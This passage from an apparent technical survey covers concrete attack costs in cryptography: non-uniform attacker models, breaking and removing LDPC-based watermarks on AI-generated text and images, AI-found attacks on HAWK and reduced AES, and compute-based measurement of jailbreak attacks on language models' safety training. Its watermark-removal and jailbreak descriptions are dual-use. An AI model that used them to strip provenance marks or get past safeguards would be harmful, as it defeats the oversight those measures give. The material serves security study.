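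Koblitz and Menezes argued against modelling attackers as non-uniform in *Another look at non-uniformity* (2012). A typical theorem has the form "if this problem is hard, this scheme is secure". Giving attackers advice strengthens the conclusion, but it also strengthens the assumption, because the problem must now be hard even for attackers with advice. Neither version of the theorem implies the other. Most evidence that a problem is hard comes from people who have tried to solve it using only advice they could obtain.

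Koblitz and Menezes's main example is Bellare's 2006 security proof for NMAC, which uses a hash function to make message tags. Bellare concluded that NMAC with the hash function MD5 was secure up to about 2^44 queries for messages of up to 2^20 blocks. But his proof used a pair of messages that must exist and that nobody knows how to find. The hash function's main component therefore had to withstand attackers who are given similar information, called advice, and Bellare had considered only attackers without it. When Koblitz and Menezes allowed for simple attacks with advice, the guarantee fell to at most 2^22 queries, or about four million.

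Bernstein and Lange reject two defences of the usual definition. The first is that attackers can spread the work of preparation over many targets. They reply that even with 2^40 targets, about a trillion, preparing the attack on P-256 would take 2^130 steps per target. The second is that overestimating attackers is at least safe. They give the example of a user of DSA, a signature scheme with two key sizes, who can't increase both. If this user trusts the definition, they will strengthen the part that seems weak at the expense of the other, and lose several bits of real security.

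Bernstein and Lange recommend two changes. The first is to measure attacks by chip area multiplied by time, which accounts for the hardware needed to store large tables. By this measure, preparation gives almost no advantage against P-256. The second is to count only attacks that a small program could generate with limited resources.

The three-way theorem does not assume that any problem is hard, so Koblitz and Menezes's objection does not apply to it. Allowing advice strengthens results about what no attacker can do, since a watermark that defeats every circuit of a given size also defeats every real copier of that size. However, it weakens results about what some defender can do, because the theorem also gives advice to the party that uses the scheme, and the defence may be a circuit that nobody can find. The proofs for hidden backdoors and output watermarks do assume that certain problems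 are hard, so their guarantees hold against non-uniform attackers only if those problems stay hard for attackers with advice.

### Hardware, queries and samples

At a billion keys a second, one machine needs 37 years to try 2^60 keys, while 10,000 machines need 32 hours. The total work is the same, so a limit on elapsed time means little without a limit on the number of machines. Circuit size accounts for the number of machines, and so does the product of chip area and time. The product also accounts for moving data around a chip. For multiplying two n-bit numbers, it grows as about n^1.5, although the number of steps grows only slightly faster than n.

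Some attacks do not speed up much with more machines. In Zhang and colleagues' random walk, each change starts from the last text the attacker accepted, so the steps of one walk must run in order. If each step takes a second, 1,000 steps take 17 minutes however many machines the attacker has. Extra machines only let the attacker test several changes at once or clean several texts at once. For protocols like Merkle's, Barak and Mahmoody describe a trade-off between speed and total work. Their own attack makes about n² queries one after another, while a later attack needs only n rounds of simultaneous queries but makes about n³ queries in all.

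Queries need a limit separate from the one on computing time because the defender often controls them, as when an attacker who can rent more computers cannot get more access to a private detector. In the watermark of Christ, Gunn and Zamir, two responses have the same opening with probability at most 2^(−λ), and a repeated opening could reveal the watermark. Among Q responses, the chance of any repeat is at most about Q²/2^(λ+1). With four billion responses, this bound is about one half for λ = 64 and about 2^(−65) for λ = 128, however little computing the observer does.

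In adaptive data analysis, an analyst asks a series of questions about a population, each of which may depend on earlier answers, and a program must answer accurately from n samples. Engineers do something similar when they repeatedly adjust a model to improve its score on the same test set. Efficient programs can handle about n² such questions, or about 100 million for 10,000 samples. *Adaptive Data Analysis in a Balanced Adversarial Model* (2023) examines whether this limit still holds when the analyst has no inside knowledge of the population. It shows that if such an analyst could defeat every efficient program using the approach of all known attacks, the attack would provide a form of public-key cryptography. Without such cryptography, efficient programs might be able to answer more than n² questions from these analysts.

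A limit on circuit size restricts both samples and computation, so we can't tell from it which one the attacker lacks. For example, in Głuch and colleagues' watermark made of hidden positives, the copier has too few labelled examples, and faster computers would not help.

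## What attacks have cost in practice

A successful attack puts an upper limit on a scheme's security. If the attack takes 2^40 steps, the scheme is not secure against anyone who can take that many. The attack does not give a lower limit, because there may be a faster one that nobody has found. The theorems on backdoors and watermarks depend on lower limits, which in most cases come from hardness assumptions. Experiments can show that an assumption is false or that a key is too short, but not that a scheme is safe.

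### Detecting a watermark in four million steps

In December 2025, *Cryptanalysis of LDPC-Based Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes* gave the first estimates of how much computation it takes to attack Christ and Gunn's codes at realistic sizes. The owner of such a code holds secret checks, each a small set of positions at which every codeword has an even number of 1s before noise is added. The paper attacks the public-key version, in which a published matrix lets anyone make codewords.

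The matrix has one row for each position in the codeword. If three positions form a check, their rows add up to zero (counting 1 + 1 as 0). To find checks without trying every set of three rows, an attacker adds up pairs of rows from one half of the matrix, sorts the sums, and looks for single rows in the other half that equal one of them. Each match reveals a check. A few checks are enough to detect a watermark, so the attacker needs only a small sample of pairs. The search takes about 2^22 (four million) operations, which a laptop can do in well under a second.

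A second method exploits a flaw in the program that generates keys. In the version for text, the program picks the first 1% of the rows at random and makes every other row by adding a few of those together. When each check covers three positions, it adds two rows at a time. For a code of 131,072 bits, it makes about 130,000 rows from only 860,000 possible pairs, so some pairs are almost certain to repeat. A repeated pair produces identical rows at two positions, and those positions always agree before noise, which reveals the watermark.

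The researchers tested both methods on a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and on Stable Diffusion, an image generator. They used 128 keys for each setting and 16 texts or images for each key. The detection rates below are only for keys on which the method worked.

| Content and size of check | Method | Keys it worked on | Marked content detected | Unmarked content flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
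| Text, 3 positions | Finding checks | 100% | 61% | 0% |
| Text, 3 positions | Identical rows | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Text, 4 positions | Finding checks | 100% | 98% | 0% |
| Text, 4 positions | Identical rows | 63% | 59% | 10% |
| Images, 3 positions | Finding checks | 100% | 93% | 0% |
| Images, 3 positions | Identical rows | 100% | 96% | 0% |
| Images, 4 positions | Finding checks | 79% | 66% | 4% |
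| Images, 4 positions | Identical rows | 2% | 100% | 0% |

The text results matter less than they seem to, because that watermark was unusable. At ordinary settings, even the owner's detector could not find it, so the researchers had to raise the model's temperature, which makes its choices more random. At 1.4, the detector found the watermark in 60% of texts, but the texts often switched between languages. The researchers ran the attacks at 1.8, where the text was almost unreadable. The results on images are more serious because the image watermark does work. The attacks on it also succeeded when the attacker had only a different version of Stable Diffusion, though sometimes less often.

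A third method removes the watermark. An attacker who flips bits at random will undo some of the errors that the owner's noise introduced, but one who knows where those errors are can avoid them. The detector in the earlier example makes 10,000 checks on three positions each, with a cut-off of 4,000 failures. If 10% of bits are already wrong and the attacker flips 12% at random, 19.6% end up wrong, about 3,880 checks fail, and the detector still finds the watermark. Flipping the same number of bits but choosing only correct ones leaves 22% wrong, so about 4,120 checks fail and the detector misses the watermark.

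To locate the noise, the attacker guesses that a set of positions has no errors, solves a system of linear equations, and starts again if the guess was wrong. For the image watermark with three-position checks, this takes about 2^57 operations. In a test on 100 images, the researchers then removed the watermark from 67% by changing each pixel by at most 8 levels out of 255, and from 96% with a limit of 16. The published code for this test seems to start from data saved while generating the images, so it may not include the 2^57 operations. The paper also doesn't compare this attack with a simpler one that skips those operations and works against the signs read from the image, about 93% of which already match the owner's codeword.

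### Weak settings and intact assumptions

The 2^22 figure is for checks on three positions. Christ and Gunn's proof requires the number of positions to grow with log n, so it does not cover this case. Gunn, Zhao and Song mostly used three because their scheme also recovers a hidden message, which requires small checks. They suggested seven for stronger secrecy, and at that size the fastest of the three attacks takes about 2^45 operations.

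The paper offers several repairs. If the program picks the checks first and derives the matrix from them, identical rows become very unlikely, though generating a key then takes on the order of n^3 steps instead of n^2. Adding more noise to image codewords makes the noise harder to locate. Larger checks and longer codes make the checks harder to find.

None of this brings text to 128-bit security, meaning that the best attack takes about 2^128 operations. The removal attack is the obstacle, and the number of operations it takes grows exponentially with the number of basic strings that the owner combines into codewords. The paper keeps the number of strings small enough for them to look random despite the checks, and longer codes allow more strings. With a code of 2^17 bits, locating the noise takes at most about 2^74 operations, whatever the size of the checks. With 2^24 bits, it still takes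 at most 2^122. A code that long would need about 520,000 tokens of text, even at a generous 32 bits per token. The paper puts the longest output of current models at 32,768 tokens, and an output four times as long would still be only a quarter of the length needed. For images, the largest available list of starting numbers has 2^16 entries.

This limit depends on the rule for the number of basic strings, and the paper leaves the best choice open. An owner who relies on the planted XOR assumption could use more of them, but text would still be a problem. With a code of about a million bits, finding the checks takes 2^128 operations only if each check has about 15 positions. By the paper's formula, the detector then tolerates at most 8% wrong bits, while the almost unreadable DeepSeek text had 20%.

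The attacks therefore break particular settings and one key-generation program. They do not refute planted XOR or the hardness of learning parity with noise, and according to the paper, security would again rest on those two assumptions if the parameters were large enough. As described, the attacks also need the published matrix. An owner who keeps it secret avoids them, but then anyone able to add the watermark can also detect it. Christ and Gunn do not appear to have published a reply.

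### Attacks found by AI models

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes two attacks that its model Claude Mythos Preview found for about $100,000 each. One was on HAWK, a signature scheme that had reached the third round of a competition run by NIST, the US standards institute. HAWK hides a very regular lattice by transforming it. In *HAWK*, van Gent and Pulles (2025) had shown that anyone who knew a suitable symmetry of this lattice could halve the scheme's security in bits. Mythos found such a symmetry and turned it into an attack in about 60 hours, with occasional guidance from a researcher who was not an expert on lattices.

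| Version of HAWK | Cost of the best earlier attack | Cost of the new attack |
|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256 | 2^64 | 2^38 |
| HAWK-512 | 2^150 | 2^108 |
| HAWK-1024 | 2^288 | 2^182 |

In *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1*, Straznickas and Weis recovered a HAWK-256 key in a few hours on one server. HAWK-256 exists only as a target for attackers, according to The Hacker News (2026). The two full versions are still out of reach, since an attack requiring 2^108 gates would take about ten million years on a machine that evaluates 10^18 gates a second. The attack does not apply to Falcon, a related signature scheme, or to lattice cryptography in general.

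The new attack still takes exponential time, so it does not break HAWK by the standard of polynomial-time security. But HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme from the competition the next day. One of them, Léo Ducas, says in Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* that HAWK can still be used securely, but not efficiently enough to compete. He adds that a person reached similar results later the same week.

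A month earlier, four researchers had proposed a polynomial-time attack on HAWK that relied on unproven estimates. *On AI & Cryptanalysis* (Saarinen, 2026) describes testing the attack with the help of AI models. The estimates implied that doubling the dimension would require about eight times as many attempts. When Saarinen doubled it from 8 to 16, a quantity tied to the number of attempts grew about 360-fold, and none of 51 trials succeeded. Small experiments can therefore expose false claims about attacks as well as about security.

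The other attack was on a seven-round version of AES-128, which scrambles its input in ten rounds when used in full. Mythos improved the best attack of its type by finding a way to avoid guessing a value with 256 possibilities. This made the attack 200 to 800 times faster and reduced the seven-round version's security by about 8 to 10 bits. The attacker still needs the victim to encrypt 2^105 chosen inputs, which would take more than a quadrillion years at a billion per second. The full cipher is unaffected. Mythos found the attack in about a week, but two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct.

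Other results show that the best known attack can be much slower than the best possible one. For LEA, a cipher for small devices, the best published attack on 13 of its 24 rounds took about 2^86 steps. Anthropic reports that Mythos found one that runs in under an hour on a desktop computer. Saarinen used AI to develop an attack on McEliece encryption, which hides a structured error-correcting code, and recovered keys from a public challenge. For one key, labeled 252 because a simple search for it would take 2^252 steps, the attack took about six minutes on a laptop.

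These challenge keys had unusual parameters, and the result does not break standard McEliece. It is still relevant to watermarks because the newer code of Christ, Golowich and colleagues also relies on scrambling a structured code. However, Saarinen's attack starts from a public description of the scrambled code, while someone studying watermarked text sees only noisy codewords.

*CryptanalysisBench* (2026) measures this ability with 191 tasks, drawn mostly from four NIST competitions. Some of the schemes have known practical attacks, some have none, and the rest are ciphers in everyday use. According to the abstract, reprinted in Schneier on Security's *Measuring LLMs' Ability to Perform Cryptanalysis* (2026), five models broke 65% to 86% of the schemes with known attacks and between 6 and 12 full-strength schemes with no known practical attack. The models also found an error in the published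 security proof of a scheme called KINDI. A model's failure to break a scheme is weak evidence that the scheme is secure, since stronger models have already replaced those five.

### New results on the underlying assumptions

In November 2026, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm for some versions of learning with errors in which the random numbers follow an algebraic pattern. For a fixed number of components, it takes n^(O(log n)) steps, slightly more than polynomial. A panel of cryptographers reviewed it in CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). The algorithm does not help ordinary computers, and it does not help quantum computers solve the plain version of the problem, which the theorems described earlier assume is hard. Other papers in the same release strengthen the case for that assumption.

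This growth rate is misleading at the sizes in use. The NIST encryption standard based on these patterned problems uses n = 256, for which n^(log n) is only 2^64. But CIRG estimates that breaking even the smallest version of the standard with the new attack would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations, because the notation leaves out large constants. Older attacks need far fewer operations, though still too many to be practical. The panel expects researchers to improve the new attack.

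In an even more extreme case, an OpenAI model refuted the exponential time hypothesis in October. The hypothesis said that solving certain logical formulas takes exponential time in the worst case. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that the new algorithm runs an exhaustive search on every formula with fewer than 2^131071 variables, far more than any computer could store.

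The refutation narrows an assumption that Garg and colleagues need to keep their signatures short, which is that some one-way function takes exponential time to invert. Inverting a function whose circuit has only a constant number of gates per input bit means solving a formula of about the same size as the circuit, which, given the refutation, does not take exponential time. Functions with larger circuits may still meet the requirement.

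Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement on 5 December that unreleased models had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the companies will not publish their methods, so nobody outside them can estimate what the attacks cost. The companies have not named the algorithms either. A US government list of systems to check led one cryptographer to infer that 256-bit elliptic curves are weaker than people thought (*An AI-found attack on lattice cryptography*, 2026). The security firm Bitsight reads the same list as a checklist that implies no such weakness.

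### Plotting success against computation

Language models have no key length, and tests of their safeguards usually report how often an attack succeeds within a fixed number of attempts. This counts all attempts equally, however much computation each one takes. In June 2026, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues proposed in *Risk Under Pressure* to count the attacker's arithmetic operations instead. A model with N parameters uses about 2NL operations to process L tokens, and computing gradients takes about 4NL more.

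Their "risk-compute curve" plots the share of harmful requests that an attack has got a model to answer against the average number of operations spent so far. They summarise each curve by the computation at which the share first reaches 50% and by its average efficiency, which is meant to show how much risk the attacker gains per operation. The paper defines average efficiency as the area under the curve divided by the total computation, but this gives the curve's average height, which is not a rate per operation.

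The tests covered ten models with up to 8 billion parameters, using up to ten steps per request. One attack picks from ready-made templates, another has a second model rewrite the request, and a third uses the target's gradients. The table gives the computation, in trillions of operations, needed to reach 50% on a standard set of 200 harmful requests.

| Model | Templates | Rewriting | Gradients |
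|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 8.2 | 15.5 | 20.0 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 22.8 | 38.9 | 399.7 |
| Tulu 3 after training on example answers | 52.4 | Not reached | Not reached |
| Tulu 3 after its final training stage | 25.7 | 72.4 | 503.6 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | 21.2 | 31.3 | Not reached |
| The same Qwen3 model with extra safety training | 24.5 | 44.8 | 189.0 |

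Attacking the larger Qwen2.5 model with gradients took 20 times as much computation as attacking the smaller one, but attacking it with templates took less than three times as much. An attacker would choose the templates, so the extra size gave little protection. Later training made Tulu 3 easier to attack, and safety training made Qwen3 more resistant to two attacks but less resistant to the third. The computation needed for the template attack on the safety-trained Qwen3 also varied about fivefold between kinds of harm.

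The totals are doubtful because the formula behind them includes a judge with 8 billion parameters that reads about 1,800 tokens or more at each step. Reading 1,800 tokens once takes about 29 trillion operations, which is more than several of the totals in the table. If the totals leave out part of the judge's work, the true ratios between models would be smaller than the table's. In any case, the totals are tiny by cryptographic standards. The largest is about 2^49 operations, which would take about five seconds on a chip that performs 100 trillion a second.

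Unlike most security proofs, a risk-compute curve needs no unproven assumption, but it covers only the attacks someone ran. "Not reached" means ten steps of one attack were not enough. A better attack would give a higher curve, and the data don't limit how much higher. Ehghaghi and colleagues did not test attacks designed around a particular model's defences. They cite a 2025 study by Nasr and colleagues in which such attacks got past 12 recent defences more than 90% of the time, although the defences' original tests had reported attack success rates near zero.
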